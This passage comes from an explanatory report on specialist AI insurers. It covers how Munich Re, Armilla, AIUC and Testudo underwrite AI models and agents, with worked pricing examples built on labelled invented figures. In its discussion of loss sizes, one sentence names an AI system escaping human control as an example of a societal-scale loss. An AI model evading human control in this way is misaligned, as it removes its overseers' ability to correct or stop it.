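# Specialist AI insurers: how they assess AI systems, and whether they could underwrite catastrophic frontier risk

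## Who insures AI systems, and what do they cover?

AI insurance pays for losses that AI systems cause, such as when a chatbot misinforms a customer, a fraud-detection model lets too much fraud through, or an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human oversight) deletes a company's database. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold this cover for several years. A wider market formed in 2025 and 2026, when three young firms, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), began to offer policies backed by established insurers, several of them at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. Before selling a policy, these specialists have to underwrite it, which means deciding whether to insure the system, on what conditions and at what price.

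The largest policies so far pay up to about $50 million, while an accident or attack involving the most capable AI models could, on some estimates, cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect insurers to use these small policies to test ways of insuring the large risks. The paper is not neutral, since its lead author works for AIUC. But its co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

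### A wrong promise and what it costs to insure

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement discount that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. One discounted fare is a trivial sum for an airline, but an underwriter would want to know how often the chatbot makes such promises and how many customers could get the same wrong answer before anybody noticed.

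Some invented figures show how this turns into a price. Suppose an airline's chatbot holds a million conversations a year, one in 10,000 ends in a false promise that the airline must honour, and each false promise costs $800. That makes 100 false promises a year, at a cost of $80,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a botched software update makes the chatbot repeat one wrong answer to thousands of customers, at a total cost of $5 million. Multiplying that loss by its probability adds $50,000. The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is therefore $130,000 a year.

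Insurers cap what they will pay, and the cap is the policy's limit. With a limit of $3 million a year, the airline bears the last $2 million of the botched update itself, and the insurer's own expected loss drops to about $110,000. The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than that if the insurer is to stay in business. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for it:

> premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

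The first three terms, which make up the expected loss, are the cost of a failure, the failure rate per unit of use, and the amount of use. The next two adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry it works in, because a mistake in financial services tends to cost more than the same mistake in a stockroom. The last is a surcharge for accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. If all three adjustments equal 1 and the margin is 20%, the airline pays $110,000 ÷ 0.8, or $137,500, for its $3 million of cover.

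The probability of a loss is the difficult term to estimate. Motor insurers estimate it from decades of accident records. A new chatbot has no such records, so the specialists test the system and estimate its failure rate from the results.

Whether the airline can then collect depends on how the policy words its trigger, the event that obliges the insurer to pay. Armilla's policy would have applied to the Air Canada case only if the chatbot had performed well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. On that reading, the airline in the example could claim for the botched update but perhaps not for the 100 scattered errors, which testing would have predicted.

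Policies also contain exclusions, clauses that remove cover for a named kind of loss. A chatbot's owner usually rents the underlying model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so one fault in that model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the model. This exclusion could leave the airline to pay for its chatbot's false promise, because such promises often originate in the model and the insurer could refuse the claim if the logs were good enough to show it.

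The airline's older policies for professional errors or cyber incidents probably neither name nor exclude AI, so a court might find that they also cover losses caused by AI. Insurers call this silent cover. The specialists sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes losses caused by AI and has its own definitions, trigger and limit.

### Managing general agents and Lloyd's

In the example, the insurer takes in $137,500 and could owe $3 million within the year, so someone has to hold capital to cover a claim, and start-ups rarely have enough. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025), and a single total loss under the largest policy Armilla now offers would exceed that. Specialists therefore usually work as managing general agents (MGAs), which underwrite policies with other insurers' capital. The MGA assesses the customer, sets the terms and issues the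 policy. The insurers behind it receive the premium, less the MGA's commission, and pay the claims.

Much of the capital for AI policies comes from Lloyd's, a marketplace of syndicates, which are pools of capital that take on risks and pay claims. A syndicate can authorize an outside managing general agent (MGA) to accept risks on its behalf. Their contract, called a binder, sets the kinds of risk the MGA may accept and the most it may commit. Lloyd's calls an MGA with this authority a coverholder. Insurers commonly pass part of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so that one bad year does not exhaust their capital.

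Armilla, founded in Canada in 2020, went through all of these stages. It joined the Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for start-ups, in 2023. According to Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, it designed two products there, a warranty for AI products and a liability policy, and won further capacity from syndicates. Chaucer, a specialist insurer at Lloyd's, worked with it on the warranty and then sponsored its application to become a coverholder, which succeeded in 2024. In April 2025 the two launched the liability policy for American customers. Chaucer (2025) says it leads the binder, which in Lloyd's practice means that it agrees the terms with Armilla and any other insurers on the contract follow them. Chaucer belongs to the China Re group, one of the world's largest reinsurers, and is backed by the group's financial resources, according to Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability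 Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*.

So when an American company makes a claim, Chaucer's capital is at risk on an AI system that Armilla assessed. An MGA that depends on commission gains from selling more policies, while the insurer bears the losses from careless selection, at least at first. Insurers can protect themselves by narrowing the binder, or by declining to renew it when claims are high. The market's main liability products date from 2025 and 2026, so this check has had little time to work.

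Testudo, also a graduate of the Lloyd's programme, shows how the limit depends on these backers. It launched in January 2026 with limits of up to $8.5 million for American companies, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. Later that year Atrium, a Lloyd's insurer, announced that it and QBE had joined Apollo on Testudo's panel of insurers and reinsurers, and that the limit had risen to $9.25 million. Since the limit rose by only $750,000, the two new insurers seem to have been at least as interested in sharing the existing risk as in enlarging it.

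### The products and their limits

The specialists sell two kinds of cover. One is the performance guarantee, which pays if a model misses an agreed, measurable target. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells it in partnership with aiSure, Munich Re's AI insurance business. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gives the example of a fraud-detection vendor that guarantees its customer a detection rate of at least 98%. The policy uses the same figure. If the tool catches less, the vendor owes its customer compensation under their contract, and the insurer reimburses the vendor. Nobody has to sue or show that the vendor was careless. Other targets might be catching 95% of defects on a production line, or valuing properties within 10% of the final sale price. Bertram says this cover dates back to 2018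 at Munich Re, when nobody marketed it as AI insurance, and that insurers already have some claims experience with it.

The guarantee suits a model whose output can be checked against the facts. A chatbot that talks about anything has no single accuracy figure, and much of the damage it can do comes through other people's claims against its owner. The agencies sell liability cover for such claims. Testudo's policy pays legal costs and damages when a third party claims over AI-generated output. Armilla's January 2026 announcement, in FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026), lists more: financial loss to others from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and from drift (a change in a model's error rate after testing), defamation, data leaks, wrong decisions by agents, property damage, and legal costs and some fines under AI regulations. It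 lists hallucination separately from "measurable underperformance", so a false promise like the one made by Air Canada's chatbot may now be easier to claim for than Armilla's earlier comment on that case implied. Only the policy wording would settle that.

Armilla has also kept the warranty. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, the warranty is called Armilla Guaranteed. AI vendors use it to promise their customers a level of performance, and a group of reinsurers stands behind the promise. The liability policy, for companies that use AI, is called Armilla Insured. In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer combined Armilla Insured with Chaucer's policies for cyber incidents and technology errors. EIN Presswire's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) lists AI limits of "$25 million or more" per organisation for the combined package, and a separate $10 million for cyber and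 technology losses. If an incident involves both a hack and a model malfunction, the claim is divided under rules agreed in advance.

AIUC concentrates on AI agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an interview summary, reports that AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, covering data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations. The summary is a weak source, and its "world's first" claim is hard to reconcile with Armilla's sales a year earlier, unless it means the first policy for a particular AI agent. Existing insurers provide the capital behind AIUC's policies, and AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's market.

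Munich Re's own limit is up to $50 million, the highest that any of the five has confirmed. A spokesman gave the figure in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, carried by the Hindustan Times.

| Firm | Product | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Who carries the risk | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Cover for AI model errors | Errors by the insured model | $50 million | Munich Re | October 2026, Hindustan Times |
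| Mosaic with Munich Re | Performance guarantee | The model misses a target written into the policy | €15 million (about $16 million) | Mosaic, in partnership with Munich Re | March 2026, The Royal Gazette |
| Armilla | AI liability | Third-party claims and regulatory action after model errors, harmful output or agent failures | $25 million or more per organisation | Lloyd's insurers led by Chaucer | February 2026, EIN Presswire |
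| AIUC | Cover for AI agents | Financial loss from hallucinations; data leaks | No separate figure; Trout and colleagues put standalone AI policies in general at up to $50 million | Existing insurers, with backing from the Lloyd's market | February 2026, TBPN Digest |
| Testudo | Generative AI liability | Third-party claims over AI-generated output | $9.25 million per insured | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | 2026, Atrium |

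The limits are not fully comparable. The €15 million limit covers only a missed accuracy target, while Armilla's $25 million limit is shared across every kind of claim it covers. An insurer can also advertise a $25 million maximum and sell mostly policies of $2 million or $3 million, so the maximum is weak evidence of how much cover customers buy.

More companies are starting to sell AI cover. Cowbell, until now a cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers the customer's own losses and claims by others, including payments an agent misdirects and runaway bills for AI usage. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised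 $10 million in October 2026. Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If it does, it would lose money if it misjudged a risk, unlike an ordinary MGA, though $10 million would not support many large policies.

### Silent cover, exclusions and the Marsh letter

A company that uses AI already holds ordinary insurance, and much of it may cover losses when AI goes wrong, even if the policies don't mention AI. Tyrone Childress, a lawyer at Jones Day who writes for policyholders, suggests in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that general liability or product liability insurance could pay for a self-driving car's accident, employment practices insurance for a discriminatory hiring tool, and cyber or property insurance for a logistics platform that breaks down.

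According to the Hindustan Times story, Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent in this way. Trout and colleagues give the same share for AI agents as of March 2026, but three of the co-authors are Aon employees, so the two figures may well be the same estimate. It is a broker's judgement, and insurers would struggle to check it because their exposure is spread across cyber, professional, directors' and general liability policies, and many have never asked customers what AI they use. Insurers are probably too optimistic about how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought that their policyholders managed it adequately, while in another, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only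 suggestive.

Under silent cover, the insurer collects no premium for the AI risk and learns of it only when a claim arrives. The customer doesn't know until then whether it is covered, which may be after a lawsuit. AI can also make familiar losses larger. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains insurers' alarm by contrasting an employee's careless e-mail, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot that can give the same bad answer to thousands.

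They have responded by writing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Insurers can attach them to a commercial general liability policy, the basic policy against claims by outsiders. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third, CG 35 08, applies to liability for products and completed work. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

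These forms would have made little difference to Air Canada, whose loss was a refund and involved neither injury nor defamation, but they matter a great deal in a case like that of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because the search engine's AI summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A business would traditionally have expected its general liability policy to pay for this sort of defamation.

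Some insurers want to go further than Verisk. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include claims over a product that merely contains AI. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved the new forms at a rate above 80%, but insurers don't necessarily attach an approved form to their policies. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, and a spokesman said in October 2026 that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Chubb also has the option of using them.

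Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in the same month. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would increase both uncertainty and disputes. He said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if their insurer imposed such exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said publicly that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh negotiates for buyers, who prefer to keep their existing cover at no visible extra charge, but its argument has force. More and more ordinary products and services contain AI, and an exclusion that applied to all of them would leave customers unsure what their policies still cover. Studer conceded that agents and autonomous decision-making bring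 "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work on together.

Trout and colleagues view exclusions more favourably, as a healthy correction of a risk that insurers had mispriced, provided affirmative cover fills the gap. The specialists' business depends on whether insurers adopt exclusions. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects them to create "repurchase demand", with companies buying back the cover their old policies no longer include. Testudo markets its policy for cases where general liability insurance may not apply. If Marsh gets its way and ordinary policies keep paying for AI losses, many companies will see little reason to buy separate AI cover.

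There is still some evidence of demand. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Survey respondents didn't have to buy anything, so what businesses buy as the exclusions reach their policies at renewal will be a better test of demand.

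### Three sizes of loss

All the policies in the table cover bounded operational losses, which arise from the ordinary use of an AI system and are capped by a limit of up to tens of millions of dollars. Examples include invented discounts, leaked customer records, deleted code and bad financial advice. Trout and colleagues, who sell this insurance, call such losses the bread and butter of a healthy AI insurance market. They are hopeful that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030, roughly a hundredfold increase in four years, if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing.

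Losses larger than these are catastrophes, which in the insurance industry start at some hundreds of millions of dollars. Private insurers can bear catastrophes up to the low tens of billions, though with more difficulty as the losses grow. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a single company's loss of $400 million or $500 million. He worries more about a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. The largest AI developers may already face potential liabilities above the low tens of billions, and no insurer sells them AI cover that large.

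A societal-scale loss exceeds the low tens of billions of dollars, which is more than private insurers could absorb. Trout and colleagues give as examples the collapse of critical infrastructure, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to build, and an AI system that escapes human control. For comparison, they cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States over $10 trillion in health-related losses alone. Private insurers could cover a first layer of such a loss, but governments would have to provide most of the money through a state backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. Writers on AI policy often use "catastrophic" for losses of this third size, while insurers also use the word for much smaller losses.

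The boundaries are rough, and some losses fall between the first two sizes. Wolf River's $110 million claim, for example, is more than double the limit of the largest AI policy but smaller than what an insurer would call a catastrophe. Small losses can also add up. If a fault in one shared model caused total losses on 1,000 policies with limits of $25 million each, insurers would owe $25 billion, even though each policy covered only a bounded operational loss.

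## How does Munich Re price the risk that a model misses its target?

A performance guarantee is easier to price than liability cover because whether it pays depends on a single agreed number. Munich Re sells such guarantees under the name aiSure. It insured its first model, a fraud detector, in 2018 and its first language model a year later. Few companies wanted the cover at first (Banham, 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*), and Munich Re set up a dedicated team only in 2021.

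The team still treats every application as a separate case. Peter Bärnreuther, one of its underwriters, described the process in the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025). The applicant fills in a form about what the model does, its type and how the applicant measures its performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built the model.

### Vendors' guarantees and firms' own models

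Bärnreuther sees more business from vendors than from companies that use AI themselves. A start-up with a good model may still fail to sell it to a bank or a factory, because the buyer has no track record to judge it by. The start-up can promise compensation if the model underperforms, but a small company's promise is worth little and puts a liability on its balance sheet. Munich Re's backing makes the promise credible.

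One example is TWAICE, a German company whose software estimates the state of health of electric vehicle batteries (roughly, how much of their original capacity is left). Manufacturers would otherwise have to remove a battery and test it in a plant or laboratory, which is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. In *guaranteed performance or your money back*, TWAICE promises that if its estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times what it paid TWAICE. TWAICE says that Great Lakes, a Munich Re subsidiary, backs the guarantee. According to an interview in Carrier Management, the multiple applies to the price of the battery, which would make the guarantee far more expensive, but TWAICE's own wording ties it to the software fee. So if a customer paid €100 to have a battery monitored, an estimate off by more than 2% would cost the insurer €800, whatever happens to the vehicle.

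Fraud detection works in much the same way. FUGU sells software that tells online shops which payments to accept. When an accepted payment turns out to be fraudulent, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback). With Munich Re's backing, FUGU can guarantee shops against chargebacks on payments it told them to accept.

The other form of cover is for companies that use a model in their own operations, whether they built, bought or adapted it. The policy pays for the company's own loss, since no vendor has promised anything. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of an unnamed large regional bank that wants a model to value properties before it grants mortgages. The bank's professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes, used to protect it when a human valuer set the price too high. Munich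 Re reviews the model and covers the loss if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made".

That last condition would be awkward to apply, because somebody would have to judge what a human valuer would have said about a particular house. A threshold such as "within 10% of the sale price" avoids the problem, as does the 2% threshold for battery estimates.

Cover for a company's own model also depends on how much the model decides without human review. iTOO, an insurer that launched aiSure in South Africa in March 2026, applies the policy to decisions a model makes by itself. If a lawyer checks an AI-written draft, a mistake in it falls under professional indemnity instead, as iTOO's product lead explained in IT-Online's *iTOO partners with Munich Re on AI performance insurance* (2026). An underwriter therefore has to know how often the output is wrong and whether someone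 reviews it before anyone acts on it.

### From the metric to the threshold

Munich Re and the vendor first have to agree on a metric. Suppose a vendor wants to guarantee that its software catches 98% of fraudulent payments. The software could catch 100% by blocking every payment, so a sensible guarantee also needs to limit false alarms. Bärnreuther mentions a solar-power software company that guarantees it will detect 100% of faults and raise no false alarms. The parties also have to agree on where the guarantee applies. Michael Berger, then head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, told the research firm Emerj that the insurer works out with the vendor where the model performs reliably and does not guarantee its performance outside those uses. For example, a detector tested on European card payments might be insured only for those.

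Munich Re then reviews where the model's data came from, who labelled it, whether the labelling stays consistent, how the vendor trained and tested the model, and how it monitors and retrains it. Consistent labelling matters because if the staff who mark past payments as fraudulent change their criteria, the measured error rate changes even though the model has not. For specialised products, Munich Re brings in its own experts, such as its cybersecurity staff when a model predicts malware.

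The underwriters then examine the model's results on data not used in training. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on those is weak evidence of how it will handle new cases. An overall average can also hide weaknesses. *Insuring AI*, a presentation to actuaries by Prosiegel, Munich Re's underwriting lead for North America, lists stress tests, variation over time and variation across subsets of the data as parts of the review. A detector that catches 98% of fraud overall but only 80% on foreign cards would become a worse risk if its customer expanded abroad.

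From these results Munich Re estimates a probability distribution for the metric, meaning the range of error rates that the model might show in use and how likely each one is. Its researchers have published some of the statistics behind this step. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, start from the confidence that a classification model attaches to each answer. Models are often overconfident, so the researchers correct the confidence with held-out examples whose right answers they know. If a model was right in only 88% of the cases where it claimed to be about 95% sure, the correction replaces 95% with 88%. The estimated error rate is the average remaining doubt:

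> estimated error rate = (1 ÷ m) × Σ (1 − corrected confidence in answer i), summed over m representative inputs

The m inputs need no labels, so an insurer could apply the formula to recent cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Ghandwani and colleagues compare several such corrections with their own method, which is based on conformal prediction. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their method works in reverse, starting from the model's answer and estimating the probability that it is right. They prefer overestimating the risk to underestimating it, because the user is then over-prepared for errors. They report that the method overestimated the risk in their image classification experiments, though they could not prove that it always would. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning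 algorithms* (2023), an earlier paper on models that predict quantities such as prices, aims for estimates that provably do not understate the risk.

These methods work only if live data resemble the data used for the correction. Otherwise, the estimated error rate can be badly wrong, even if the researchers computed it carefully.

The underwriter uses the distribution to set the threshold. Prosiegel describes the product as "insuring the risk of errors above expectation", so the premium does not have to cover every mistake. A vendor whose detector misses 1% of fraud on average might guarantee that it will miss no more than 2%. If the vendor guaranteed 1%, the model would miss that target in roughly every second year, and the cover would cost more. A guarantee of 100%, like the solar company's, makes every error a potential claim, and Bärnreuther says this raises the price. He was still comfortable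 with the solar company's guarantee because it had plenty of data.

Most payouts grow with how far the model falls short of its target. Berger gives the example of a company whose model ranks harmful social media posts so that human moderators see the worst ones first. If the model performs badly, the platform needs more moderators or longer shifts, and the guarantee pays for the extra work. Scaling the payout this way also discourages cheating. If a policy paid its full limit as soon as the model's errors passed a threshold, a policyholder just below it would have a strong incentive to find one more error.

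Once the policy is running, the vendor locks the model's predictions and later compares them with what happened. For fraud or house prices, the outcome becomes known in the ordinary course of business. With loans, it is harder to tell whether the model was at fault. MKIII, whose model helps American credit unions decide whom to lend to, is insured against defaults in excess of the model's predictions. According to Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?*, the policy pays only if the excess is due to errors by the model. But borrowers also default because they lose their jobs in a recession, and separating that from a bad prediction could be contentious. Munich Re's product page *aiSure* lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes that MKIII's insurance covers, which suggests there is no sharp line between model errors and the effects of a bad economy.

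Another insurer, Mosaic, has underwritten and sold the policies through its own cyber specialists since February 2026, in a partnership where Munich Re provides the technical foundation, according to Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Mosaic's Dennis Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is "not a one-size-fits-all number". Mosaic sets it for each risk, based on the model and what the vendor has promised its customer. Before offering cover, Mosaic asks for historical data comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and uses them to check whether the promise is realistic.

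This requirement limits who can buy a guarantee. Vendors with no history need one most but are the hardest to insure. Munich Re also claims in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it has methods to price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time. These might eventually make small policies cheap enough to sell in large numbers, but Bärnreuther's account of looking at each case "very carefully" suggests that people still did most of the assessment in late 2025.

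### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures, not Munich Re's. A model makes 100 errors in 2,000 tests, an error rate of 5%. Its vendor guarantees a rate of no more than 7%, and the insurer owes $1 million if the model makes more than 70 errors in its next 1,000 live decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the payout is fixed and that each decision is independent of the others.

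Suppose first that the underwriter somehow knows the true error rate to be exactly 5%. The model would then make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions on average, but it could have a lucky or an unlucky run. The standard deviation, which measures how far the observed rate typically strays from the average, is:

> √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points

The threshold is 2 percentage points, or 2.9 standard deviations, above the average. Under a normal distribution, a result that high has a probability of about 0.2%. The expected loss is 0.2% of $1 million, or $2,000.

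In reality the underwriter has only the test result. A model with a true rate of 5.5% could easily make 100 errors in 2,000 tests, and so could one with a rate of 4.5%. This sampling error in the test adds a second term:

> √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) = 0.84 percentage points

The threshold is now only 2.4 standard deviations away. The probability of a breach rises to about 0.9%, and the expected loss to $9,000.

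Both calculations assume that the model will perform as well in use as it did in the test. Suppose the underwriter thinks there is a 10% chance that its error rate drifts up to 6.5%. A model with that rate has about a 26% chance of breaching the 7% threshold, so the overall probability is:

> 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 26% = 3.4%

| What the underwriter allows for | Probability of a breach | Expected loss |
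|---|---|---|
| Luck in the live decisions | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Luck, and sampling error in the test | 0.9% | $9,000 |
| Luck, sampling error and a 10% chance of drift | 3.4% | $34,000 |

The bell curve is an approximation. An exact calculation gives about 1.1% in the second row and hardly changes the other two.

More than three-quarters of the $34,000 expected loss comes from the possibility of drift. The 10% chance of drift is the underwriter's judgement, and no test on existing data can supply it. If the underwriter put it at 20%, the expected loss would be about $59,000. Running 20,000 tests instead of 2,000, with the same 5% error rate, would almost eliminate the sampling error but reduce the expected loss only to about $28,000.

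The underwriter can reduce the expected loss more by raising the threshold. If the vendor guaranteed 8% instead of 7%, even a model that had drifted to 6.5% would rarely breach it, and the expected loss would drop to about $3,000. But the guarantee would be worth less to the vendor's customers, who would have to put up with an error rate well above the one the vendor advertises.

### How underwriters deal with drift

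Prosiegel distinguishes two ways in which a model can go out of date. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), differs from what it was in training. In concept drift, the probability that Y is the correct answer for a given input X, written P(Y|X), changes.

A claim that Munich Re had to pay seems to have involved both. Bärnreuther recalls a company whose fraud detector had learned that short-notice hotel bookings were a good sign of fraud. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, ordinary customers began to book at short notice too, so these bookings became far more common and a weaker sign of fraud. The model raised more false alarms and missed more real fraud, and the company's staff could not retrain it quickly enough. Munich Re had "several small losses". An underwriter could not have foreseen this from the model's earlier results, because the model had worked well until customers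 changed their habits.

Drift can also be far more expensive. Bärnreuther cites a company that lost more than $300 million because its model kept overvaluing houses after prices dropped. That loss is six times the highest limit Munich Re offers.

Munich Re limits its exposure partly by writing only one-year policies, so it can raise the price or withdraw when the evidence changes. It also assesses how fast the vendor's team can respond. Bärnreuther wants to know how the team monitors the model and whether, after another shock like COVID-19, it could retrain the model and have an updated version running the next day. In the worked example, a team that quickly noticed that the error rate had risen to 6.5% could bring it back down before the model had made all 1,000 decisions. The quality of the vendor's staff therefore affects the price, although it is much harder to quantify than an error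 rate.

Drift also depends partly on the insurers' customers. Fraudsters constantly look for new ways to defeat fraud detectors, whereas TWAICE, which analyses batteries, has no such opponents. Bärnreuther nonetheless says that IT security, which includes fraud detection, is by far his team's largest source of cases, followed by renewable energy. With thousands of attempted card frauds a day, an underwriter can estimate a model's current performance very accurately and quickly see when it gets worse.

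### Generative models

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from February 2024, describes how the company would adapt its method to generative models. Errors are harder to measure in a chatbot than in a fraud detector, which gives one of two answers that eventually prove right or wrong. A chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and its users can ask about anything.

The paper proposes narrowing the insured task until it resembles a conventional prediction problem. The evaluation should cover one specified task, because a model's performance varies so much between tasks. GPT-4, for instance, beat almost all human candidates on verbal exams but failed at difficult programming problems, so one error rate for the whole model would have meant little. The developer should restrict the topics and format of users' questions. The developer and insurer then define what counts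 as a hallucination, false information or harmful content, and test the model on a representative sample of the permitted questions.

For the Air Canada chatbot from the previous section, "answers customers' questions" would be too vague to insure. "States whether a passenger is entitled to a refund under the published fare rules" is much better, because someone can check each answer against the rules. The airline would have to stop the chatbot from discussing anything else, or accept that the policy did not cover it. The test questions would also have to include bereavement fares. If they came from a month when nobody asked about those fares, the chatbot could pass with a very low error rate and still give every bereaved customer the wrong answer.

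Open-ended text is harder to grade. Munich Re suggests that the expected output could be an encoded representation inside the model instead of one fixed answer. The test would in effect compare the meanings of two answers as numbers, so differently worded answers could both count as correct. But it might miss factual errors, because an answer that promises a refund of $800 instead of $80 could have nearly the same encoding as the correct one. Where the data are too sensitive to share, as in medicine or law, Munich Re proposes continuous testing with human feedback.

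A chatbot's errors may also come in groups, which undermines the arithmetic of the worked example. Munich Re points out on its product page that AI is systematic and that a model repeats a mistake until somebody corrects it. Suppose the 1,000 live decisions were 200 different questions, each asked five times, and the model gave the same answer each time a question was repeated. The average error rate would still be 5%, but the chance of exceeding 7% would rise from 0.2% to about 8%, even with no drift and no sampling error. An underwriter who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would therefore charge far too little.

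Most generative products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company maintains and updates. An update can suddenly change the error rate, and the product's vendor may not know when it happened or why. Munich Re's paper describes three remedies for the insurer: pausing the guarantee when it detects or expects a significant decline in the foundation model, adjusting the threshold, or changing the price. These protections make sense for Munich Re, especially because one update could affect many policyholders at once. But the customer would lose its cover, or pay more for it, just when the model had become more likely to fail. Buyers should check for such clauses before relying on the guarantee.

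Copyright and privacy risks are harder still to price, because a court decides whether a violation has occurred. Researchers can measure how similar a generated picture is to a protected one, but not how similar it must be for a judge to find infringement. Munich Re's answer is to agree with the customer on a narrower definition of a violation than the legal one. It can then test how often the model's output exceeds an agreed degree of similarity, or simulate many attempts to extract private data and count how many succeed. To turn that success rate into a frequency of losses, the insurer also has to estimate how often anybody will try. The customer could still lose a lawsuit over a picture that passed the agreed test.

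The paper presents these ideas largely as plans. Munich Re now offers liability cover for hallucinations and copyright infringement by generative models, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its researchers are still working on the statistics. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which came mainly out of an internship at the company, presents a method intended to keep estimates of a language model's uncertainty valid when the questions differ from those used to calibrate it. If the method proved reliable, it would deal with some of the covariate shift that makes chatbots hard to price, but it could not predict what the next version of a foundation model will do.

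### Frequent, small losses

Munich Re's product page for aiSure describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events", in contrast to traditional policies against catastrophic loss. The company notes that such events can still add up to a significant loss or lead to a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

An insurer can estimate this kind of risk from test results. A model that makes 100 errors in 2,000 tests probably has a true error rate between about 4% and 6%, and a few months of live results will narrow the range further. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in 2,000 tests at all. Even if the model passed every test, the underwriter could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 0.15%, which is 150 times the true rate. If each failure costs $800, the insurer can start with a low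 limit, watch the claims and correct its price at the next renewal, but if a single failure could cost billions of dollars, the insurer may have nothing to learn from before the first claim.

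## How do Armilla, AIUC and Testudo assess generative AI and agents?

Liability insurance is harder to price than a performance guarantee, because the insurer pays for a model's error only if it harms somebody who then makes a claim, and the cost then depends on lawyers and courts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's chatbot gives customers bad advice 1,000 times a year. In 5% of these cases the customer loses money, and 2% of the customers who lose money sue, which makes one lawsuit a year. Defending it costs $100,000 whoever wins, and half the time the company also pays $400,000 in damages or a settlement. The expected loss is:

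> 1,000 × 5% × 2% × ($100,000 + 50% × $400,000) = $300,000

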